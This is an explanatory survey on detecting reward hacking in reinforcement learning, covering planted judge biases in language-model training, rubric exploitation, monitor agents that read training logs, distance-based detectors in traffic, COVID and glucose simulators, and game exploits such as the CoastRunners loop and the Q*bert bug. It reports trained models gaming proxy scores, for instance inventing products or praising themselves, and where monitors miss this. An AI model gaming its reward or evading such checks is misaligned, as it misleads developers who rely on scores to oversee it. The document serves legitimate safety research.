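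It leaves out how often the feature occurs at all. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes experiments that gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters a hidden reward for using one arbitrary word in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The starting percentages match 50, 10, 2 and 1 stories out of 640, so the lowest rates are very rough.

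The scoring of the legitimate task also affected how quickly the model exploited the bias. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect always rewarded the word "silver" and changed only how it scored the visible writing task. When an answer had to pass every check, which it almost never did, the word appeared in half of all answers by step 38. When the score was an average over seven checks, which let the model improve gradually, the word reached that level at step 77. The company thinks the two rewards compete, and that the hidden one dominates when the model has little left to learn from the visible one.

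In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with a known loophole and found that the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems also affected when exploitation became common. That point varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe, and a model that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach it sooner.

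### How steeply it grows

Use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset in every CHERRL run except the one with the layout bias. The researchers think this is because Qwen3-4B has trouble producing the layout. When they explicitly asked the model for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for the words, 98.67% for the closing phrases and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the layout.

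A larger bonus barely changed the growth rate. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. For the HealthBench words, going from 20% to 60% took 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 did make onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for the words and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout.

A detector therefore can't use the same fixed threshold for the timing or steepness of a change across different flaws, even with the same model and algorithm. A detector tuned to the abrupt rise of a closing phrase would probably miss the layout bias, which is also a single planted flaw but spread gradually.

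Prime Intellect did find one regularity in timing: the variance of the hidden reward among answers to the same prompt peaked within two steps of the point where use of the word rose above 50% and stayed there. This mostly follows from arithmetic, since a feature that appears with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A model learning a good habit would produce the same peak, so the peak fails the separation test.

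The damage to quality varied with the flaw too. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The models that exploited the word and closing-phrase biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, and the self-praising model scored 36.1. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares a trained policy with the policy before training, only the self-praising model hacked its reward. The other two improved less than the model trained without a planted bias, but a developer who compared them only with the starting model would see progress. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three exploiting models from VerInstruct ended below the starting score of 31.7.

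### Biases that nobody planted

Judge models also have biases of their own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models from different companies formed a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected.

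Under the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, while the panel's overall score levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rejected share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. So the gap can widen without a planted bonus, although its size depends heavily on the judge.

Like CHERRL's clean judge, the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so its score cannot reveal when an answer exploits the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A reference evaluator that shares the training judge's rubrics can therefore understate exploitation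 considerably.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this signal tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. Under the weak judges, the training score kept rising long after that.

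The signal passes the blindness test, since it uses only the rubric and the model's own probabilities. It detects that the model has stopped improving, which eventually happens in honest training too. A plateau is suspicious mainly when the proxy score keeps climbing. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the match would vary between runs.

### Finding onset from the training log

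Many developers have only a log of prompts, answers and scores. The CHERRL paper tests a language-model agent given only such a log and the rubrics. The agent can read answers from any training step, count words and patterns, run its own Python code and keep a list of hypotheses. When it worked well, it compared early answers with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared at steps in between, and then checked more closely spaced steps around the point where it became more common.

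The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same files. They also tried a fixed monitor that read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows each detector's total errors over the six runs with exploitation.

| Detector | Distance from onset (steps) | Distance outside the onset range (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
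| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the layout run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, which is still inside the wide range for that run. Its average error in the other five runs was under 8 steps. Claude Code did worse with the same model, so the agent's tools and procedure seem to help. Both fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and access to the proxy score did not make the monitor more accurate on the rest.

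The agent located onset well, but these results give little evidence that it can detect exploitation, because all six runs contained it. The researchers report no test on the two combinations without exploitation or on training without a planted bias, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. It also read each log after training had finished, which makes it a tool for diagnosis more than for early warning. Sometimes it chose roughly the right step but gave the wrong cause. For the closing phrases on HealthBench, it chose step 75, close to the true 68, but gave the cause as padding with commentary about the answer.

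The comparison over time may be what makes the task feasible. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged single transcripts of AI agents, given the task and the reported outcome but no record of what happened on the host machine. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the exploiting transcripts and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is worse than chance. The small detector of Belenky and colleagues did well on single transcripts of command-line tasks, but single transcripts give an observer no earlier behaviour to compare with.

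### What averages can hide

The signals above are averages over many prompts, and an average can rise while some answers get much worse. If a judge's score goes up by one point on 50 prompts and down by three on 14, the average still rises by about 0.1. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) therefore compared answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training). The policies were small language models, about the size of GPT-2. A reward model supplied the proxy score, and a Claude model rated helpfulness from 1 to 10.

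Each transition between consecutive checkpoints is classified by which scores rose or fell. The counts below come from PPO without a KL penalty, the most aggressive setting.

| Proxy score | Judge's score | Class | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| rises | falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| falls | falls | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| falls | rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
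| unchanged | unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| only one of the two changes | | Mixed | 126 |

Reward hacking made up 37 of 256 transitions, or 14.45%. In one example from a related run, the earlier checkpoint answered a question about tax software by recommending real products, while the later one invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score rose, but the Claude judge's rating fell from 6 to 2. A second judge, from OpenAI, also gave the later answer a lower rating, 4 instead of 7.

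The classification is easy to apply, but the 14.45% probably includes a lot of noise. The four classes in which both scores move are nearly equal in size, roughly as expected if the two scores rose and fell independently. Abahana took only one rating per answer from each judge, so a random one-point change in a rating can put a transition in the wrong class.

In 3 of the 12 settings, checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking although individual prompts did. Two of these settings had 19 and 12 cases, but the third had only one. Abahana also reports that 38 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking more than once, and takes this as evidence that reward hacking concentrates on particular prompts. However, if all 127 cases were spread at random over the 64 prompts, about 38 prompts would have two or more. Averages can hide reward hacking on individual prompts, which is reason enough to keep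 scores for each prompt, but these data don't show that certain prompts are especially vulnerable.

Abahana then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict which transitions would be reward hacking from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, such as the scores, answer length and estimated KL divergence. It reached an AUROC of 0.821 but an average precision (the precision of its alarms averaged over different levels of recall) of only 0.256. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that the two can differ so much because average precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common positive cases are. Random guessing has an average precision equal to the share of positive cases, which was 6.6% here, so the classifier scored about four times better than guessing.

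The test set had about 576 transitions, of which about 38 were reward hacking. The classifier's AUROC was 0.821, which means that on average nearly 100 honest transitions ranked above each reward-hacking one. At its chosen threshold, the classifier caught about 30 of the 38 reward-hacking transitions and wrongly flagged about 150 honest ones.

Even the 0.821 may not carry over to a new training run. Abahana assigned transitions to the training and test sets at random, so the same prompts and runs appear in both. A classifier can then do well by recognizing which run a transition comes from. Ranking all 1,920 transitions only by how common reward hacking was in their setting would give an AUROC of about 0.75. Ruling this out would require testing on runs and prompts that were entirely excluded from training.

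The classifier also fails the blindness test, because its inputs include the judges' ratings. Its strongest predictor was a high earlier rating from the Claude judge, and a low earlier proxy score also raised the predicted risk. Chance alone would produce this pattern, since a high noisy score tends to fall next time and a low one tends to rise. Abahana presents the classifier as a way to choose which answers to review. Abahana also cautions that results from GPT-2-scale models on 64 prompts, without repeated training runs, do not establish how larger systems behave.

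## Traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations: one detector tried on several tasks

Reward models and judge models both score text, so a sign that appears under both might still be specific to text. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic comparison across very different tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train policies in four simulators with nine flawed proxy rewards, then measured each policy's true reward.

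In the traffic simulator, the policy drives a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID simulator, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulator, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, using a noisy glucose reading every five minutes. In the fourth task, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

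| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls | Falls abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | no | no |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
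| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The last two columns describe what happened as the policy's neural network grew by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions. At some network size, the policy switches to a different kind of behaviour, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops.

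These transitions occur between separately trained policies of different sizes, so a single training run may not show a jump. They are mainly a problem for forecasting, because the behavior of small traffic policies did not indicate what larger ones would do. With reward models for text, by contrast, results from a few small proxies were enough for a usable forecast of a larger one.

Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the policy's actions and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm with this kind of flaw. So a "no" in the table doesn't mean a proxy is safe. More precise control in traffic and more testing in the COVID simulator lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the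 same, so monitoring the proxy reward alone would not have detected either drop.

The effect of model capability on exploitation varies by task. In the traffic simulator, only the larger networks found the trick. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold in model size for exploitation, in a coding environment. But in *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, and the stronger ones were better at building software that worked. Capability probably increases exploitation when the trick is hard to find, and reduces it when the intended solution is harder than the trick.

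In the glucose task, whether a policy counts as exploitation depends on what the designer wanted. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger policies lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. A policy that keeps the patient healthy at great expense is exploitation in the first setup but what the designer wanted in the second, so no statistic computed from the policy's behaviour alone could classify it correctly in both.

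### The highway merge

In the best-known of the nine cases, cars on an on-ramp must merge onto a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merge their cars and slow the highway traffic slightly, while policies with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge them.

Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with one kilometre to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed of all ten cars from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But if the tenth car takes more than 140 seconds to arrive, the average commute is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps growing as long as that car waits.

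The trick works because a stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, while its commute time can grow without limit. The trick doesn't look like a malfunction in a log of speeds.

The COVID policy that ignores political cost is a less clear case. The larger network tightens restrictions earlier, before intensive care units fill up, which keeps both infections and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of an epidemic may provoke unrest. Someone less concerned about unrest would call it a better policy.

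### Why the two rewards can stay correlated

Pan and colleagues found exploitation even where the proxy and true reward were positively correlated. They took two saved versions of each policy, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward, ran each for 30 episodes, and computed the correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was usually lower after training but still clearly positive, except in the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where it was negative.

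A high correlation is compatible with a falling average because some episodes are easier than others under both rewards. The numbers below are invented.

| Traffic in the episode | Early policy: proxy | Early policy: true | Trained policy: proxy | Trained policy: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Normal | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Light | 6 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |

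Within each policy the correlation is 1, because lighter traffic raises both rewards by the same amount. Yet training raised the average proxy reward from 4 to 9 and lowered the average true reward from 7 to 3. Correlation measures how scores vary around their average, so a shift in the average does not affect it. Pooling all six episodes would give a correlation of about −0.3.

So if a developer spot-checks one finished policy and finds that its high-scoring episodes are also its best ones, they have learned little about whether training helped. To find that out, the developer would have to compare policies using the true reward.

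### Polynomaly: distance from a trusted policy

Since phase transitions come with little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task, Polynomaly, for cases where nobody can observe the true reward. It works as follows:

1. A person checks one policy and accepts it as trusted. Its true reward should be decent but need not be the highest possible. Pan and colleagues used policies with small or medium-sized networks.
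2. The unknown policy runs in the simulator, for 5 episodes in traffic or 32 in COVID.
3. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in COVID, the detector records the probabilities P that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions. It also computes the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
4. It calculates a distance between P and Q.
5. It combines these distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

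The detectors use two distances. With M = (P + Q)/2, they are

Jensen-Shannon = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)

Hellinger = ½ · Σ (√p − √q)²

The Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both zero when the two policies agree exactly. Suppose that on one day of an epidemic the trusted policy tightens the rules with probability 0.1 and keeps them with probability 0.9, while the unknown policy reverses these probabilities. The Hellinger distance is 0.4 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the policies agree on the other 199 days of a 200-day episode, the mean Hellinger distance is only 0.002, but the range is 0.4. A policy that differs from the trusted one by the same moderate amount every day would have a noticeable mean and a range of zero.

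One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. They left out the ambiguous ones, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
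| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one area | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector's AUROC fell below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector differed by task, even among the three versions of the merge, which share a simulator. Replacing the mean Hellinger distance with the range raised the AUROC from 59.5% to 88.1% in COVID, but lowered it from 74.6% to 57.1% in one version of the merge. The range may suit COVID because the larger policies differ mainly in when they tighten the rules, though Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

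The samples are very small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to rank, and 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. Guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. It would match or beat the 88.1% in COVID only about 1% of the time, but that is one of fifteen results.

Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over all thresholds. For the merge with wrong weights, it is 0.824 for all three detectors. Flagging every policy would give the same score, because 7 of the 10 policies are problematic. In 5 of the 15 combinations of task and detector, the best F-1 score is no higher than the score from flagging everything.

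Polynomaly passes the blindness test once someone has vetted a trusted policy, but it has trouble with separation because the trusted policy is only decent, so any much better policy must also behave differently. A large distance from the trusted policy shows that behavior has changed, but further evidence is needed to show that the change is bad.

### Comparing where policies go instead of what they do

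Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason why distances between actions might be the wrong thing to measure. Their definition of reward hacking relies on the correlation r between the proxy R̃ and the true reward R under a base policy:

r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ̃ · (R − mean of R)/σ ]

E averages over individual situations and actions, weighted by how often the base policy produces them, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. In traffic, the base policy imitates human drivers. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But people almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the correlation doesn't measure what happens when someone does.

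Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, in a chatbot trained against a small reward model, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and can make them all look watered by standing in a sprinkler. In all five, the correlation was positive under the base policy but broke down after training on the proxy, and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. They had tuned the training to produce exploitation, so these results don't show how common it is.

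This breakdown is consistent with the positive correlations that Pan and colleagues found. They compared one policy's total rewards over whole episodes, which vary with the difficulty of the episode, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared rewards moment by moment.

Small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step to save money acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Suppose one rare action puts a patient in danger for the rest of a 200-step episode. The base policy takes it with probability 0.1% per step and the trained policy with probability 1%. The Hellinger distance between their actions is about 0.002 at each step. By the end, 18% of patients are in danger under the base policy and 87% under the trained one, and the Hellinger distance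 between these outcomes is 0.27, more than a hundred times as large.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They consider penalties based on the distance between action distributions, for a broad family of distances that includes KL divergence. For any such penalty, there is some environment where a policy improves its penalized proxy score and still earns less true reward than the base policy. Comparing the situations that two policies visit allows a guarantee instead:

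true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained policy's visits to situations and actions diverge from the base policy's. It equals the average of P/Q − 1 over the trained policy's visits, where P and Q are the visit frequencies under the trained and base policies.

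If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A proxy gain of 1.5 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 1.0 guarantees no true gain, but it doesn't show exploitation either. The formula can therefore confirm that a policy improved, but not that it exploited the proxy. It also requires an estimate of r, and it doesn't apply if the trained policy does anything the base policy never did.

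The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare but extreme departures. In the earlier example, where a policy moves a thousandth of its probability onto one-in-a-trillion outputs, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

A chatbot that answers single prompts has no influence on which prompt it gets, so measuring distance by actions or by visited situations gives the same result. Experience with KL penalties on chatbots therefore can't show which distance to use in a simulator, where each action changes what the policy faces next.

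### Results by environment

Laidlaw and colleagues used these distances as penalties during training, not as detectors. They estimated the distance between visits with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish situations visited by the base policy from those visited by the trained policy. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the chi-squared divergence and the best penalty strength for each column.

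| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
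| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions | not run |

A penalty on situations and actions together beat a penalty on actions alone in all four simulators. In the COVID and glucose simulators, the penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy. In traffic, though, distance between situations alone did worse than distance between actions.

The COVID row also shows a drawback of staying close to a base policy. In traffic and glucose, the best penalty recovered about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In COVID it recovered only 16%, which suggests that the good policies there are far from the base policy. A detector that treats distance as a sign of exploitation would probably flag them.

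The strength of the penalty transferred better than the Polynomaly detectors did. In the theory, the unit of strength is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. In these units, the best strength for a penalty on situations and actions was 0.2 in traffic, glucose and the tomato grid world. In COVID it was 0.02, but a strength of 0.2 still left the median true reward slightly above that of the base policy (−12.18). Judged by the median run, one setting would have prevented exploitation in all four simulators. A penalty on actions alone at the same strength did not prevent exploitation in traffic, where the true reward fell to about −51,000.

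This is encouraging for transfer, but it involves a penalty applied during training, and a threshold for flagging a finished policy might not transfer in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues also needed the true reward to identify the best penalty strength.

### Later tests

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found a problem with how the original method measures distance. Policies trained with it still visited situations that the base policy had never encountered, although the penalty for doing so should have been extremely large. The discriminator had received too few training updates to detect these situations, and training it longer greatly reduced such visits.

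In the COVID and glucose simulations, however, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar situations for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was undertrained or could not represent rare events. A low measured distance may therefore mean only that the discriminator is weak.

They also chose penalty strengths without using the true reward, by assuming a correlation r for each environment and looking for the best guaranteed performance. The choices ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose. This weakens the case for using a single setting for every environment, although their objective differs somewhat from the original.

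Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a distance penalty can distinguish exploitation from real improvement. In each of four grid worlds, they trained a safe policy, an exploiting policy and, using the true reward, an ideal policy. They scored each policy by its proxy reward minus λ times its distance from the safe policy, and checked whether any penalty strength λ would give the ideal policy the highest score.

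Such a λ does not always exist. Suppose the safe, ideal and exploiting policies earn proxy rewards of 10, 14 and 30, and the ideal and exploiting policies are at distances 2 and 5 from the safe one. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2, but it beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 5.3.

Opryshko and colleagues tried two distance measures and two ways of turning learned values into policies, with ten training runs each. A suitable λ existed in 26% of cases, averaged over all combinations. In one grid world, where a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable, there was never a suitable λ.

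The result is stronger evidence against using distance as a penalty than against using it to detect exploitation. In the numerical example, the exploiting policy is further from the safe policy than the ideal policy is, so a detector with a threshold between 2 and 5 would separate them. The penalty fails because the proxy reward for exploitation is large enough to outweigh it. Opryshko and colleagues do not report the measured distances, so it is unclear how often a threshold would have worked.

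Their own method forecasts how an experience would change the policy, instead of measuring distance. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm trains one copy of the policy with that experience and one without, then scores both by its current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The results were comparable to training on the true reward in the four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks.

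Comparing the policy before and after a single training step did not work reliably. By the time the behaviour changed, the algorithm's value estimate already favoured the exploit. The method also needs initial data without exploitation, which plays much the same role as a trusted policy.

People can judge whether behaviour is good or bad, which a distance measure cannot do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato tasks. An evaluator compares pairs of episodes, one from the policy trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy, and says which is better. The method uses these answers to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour the evaluator disliked.

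This method did better than a penalty for leaving the reference policy, even when the penalty used the best-performing distance. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random, so the reference only has to provide a contrast. The preferences came from the simulators' true rewards with some random noise, not from people. Human evaluators would find some comparisons harder, such as comparing two 192-step records of lockdown policy.

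## Games: loops, outlying scores and planted loopholes

Polynomaly and similar detectors need a trusted policy for comparison. Games allow something simpler, because the score is a number and people usually know how the game is meant to go. An observer with a log of play can look for four things:

- a score far outside the usual range
- an agent that keeps returning to the same states (positions in the game)
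- episodes that hardly differ from one another
- a sudden jump in the learning curve

All four pass the blindness test. The harder question is whether they separate exploitation from good play.

### Loops that collect points

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect finishing the race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle through three targets, hitting each one just as it reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

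Beating human players by 20% would not look abnormal for a game-playing agent. The better clue is that the score was higher than anyone can get by completing the course normally. Someone who knew the highest score possible that way could have spotted the problem without knowing about the lagoon. A log of the boat's positions would also have shown it circling. This is an anecdote about one agent, and OpenAI gave no learning curve or per-episode scores.

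*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small boat race with a hidden measure of true performance. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms earned high reward in it but did poorly on the hidden measure. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore gain points forever by stepping on and off one tile, while its true score stays at zero.

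The track is a ring of eight cells, so an honest lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Eight steps on and off a single tile also earn 4 points, so no statistic based on the score can distinguish the two policies. The amount of repetition can, but the difference is only one of degree, because an honest racer also returns to every cell once per lap. Over 200 steps, the honest racer visits eight cells 25 times each and the exploiting agent visits two cells 100 times each. A threshold between them would depend on the length of the track.

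Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe loops that earned little. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same bonus until the game timed out. It never reached a good score, while the human record is 82,058. Agents behaved similarly in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Only the repeated states would reveal such an agent. Its score would not be an outlier, and its learning curve would show no late jump because the agent finds the loop quickly and spends the rest of training on it.

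It is debatable whether the Bank Heist loop is exploitation or just a failure to explore. Bowling is a clearer case of exploitation. The training algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which raises the clipped reward but lowers the real score. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed these behaviours while benchmarking algorithms and did not measure how often they occur, so they are anecdotes too.

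### The Q\*bert bug and an outlier rule

An evolution strategy is an optimizer that makes many randomly altered copies of a policy, keeps the best ones and averages them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) compared two such algorithms on eight Atari games. They trained each algorithm three times per game and evaluated each final policy 30 times from slightly different starting conditions.

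In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one policy triggered a bug. After the first level, the game failed to advance, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The policy did so in only 8 of its 30 evaluations. Its average score was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the same algorithm's other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Whether a million points is abnormal depends on which human score you compare it with. It is about 70 times the human score that researchers usually cite for Q\*bert (13,455), but less than half of the human record that Toromanoff and colleagues list (2,400,000).

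A common rule for outliers uses quartiles. A quarter of the scores lie below the lower quartile Q1, and a quarter lie above the upper quartile Q3. The rule calls a high score

- a mild outlier above Q3 + 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1)
- an extreme outlier above Q3 + 3 · (Q3 − Q1)

*What are outliers in the data?*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of 90 measurements with quartiles of 429.75 and 742.25. The upper limits for mild and extreme outliers are 1,211 and 1,679.75, so the largest measurement, 1,441, is a mild outlier.

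This rule would probably flag nothing if applied to the 30 Q\*bert evaluations alone. Eight scores of 975,000 and 22 scores of 4,000 would closely match the published average and standard deviation. More than a quarter of the scores would then be high, so the upper quartile would be 975,000 and the rule would flag only scores above about 2.4 million. With seven high scores, that limit would drop to about 611,000, and the rule would flag all seven. The rule therefore works only when exploitation is fairly rare in the sample.

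Taking the reference scores from earlier in training avoids this problem. The limits in the table below are based on the average scores of all six training runs after one hour, and are applied to the best result after five hours. One of the games is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The best Breakout policy opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, a well-known strong strategy that breaks no rule.

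| Game | Q1 after one hour | Q3 after one hour | Limit for a mild outlier | Limit for an extreme outlier | Best average after five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (bug) | 1,363 | 8,069 | 18,128 | 28,188 | 263,242 |
| Breakout (real strategy) | 11.2 | 15.1 | 20.9 | 26.7 | 105.7 |

Both results are extreme outliers under the rule. A stricter limit could separate them, since the Q\*bert result is nine times its limit and the Breakout result four times. But legitimate scores in some games have no ceiling, so they could exceed any limit. In Asteroids, Toromanoff and colleagues found that an improved algorithm could keep playing and scoring after 100 hours in all five training runs, which its predecessor never did. They report no loophole there.

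An outlying score can also be a measurement error. Toromanoff and colleagues judged a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong because it seemed impossible to reach in the 30 minutes allowed. In Asterix, they found that the emulator subtracts a million points whenever the score reaches a million, so a nearly perfect agent appears to score at random. NIST advises investigating outliers before discarding them, and the quartile rule is likewise useful here for choosing which runs a person should watch.

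The learning curve doesn't distinguish exploits from legitimate play any better than the score does. Every Q\*bert run averaged below 8,300 after one hour, so the one that found the bug must have improved enormously later. But the best Breakout run also improved at least sixfold over the same period. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that their algorithms often plateau for a long time, and any discovery after a plateau is likely to look like a jump.

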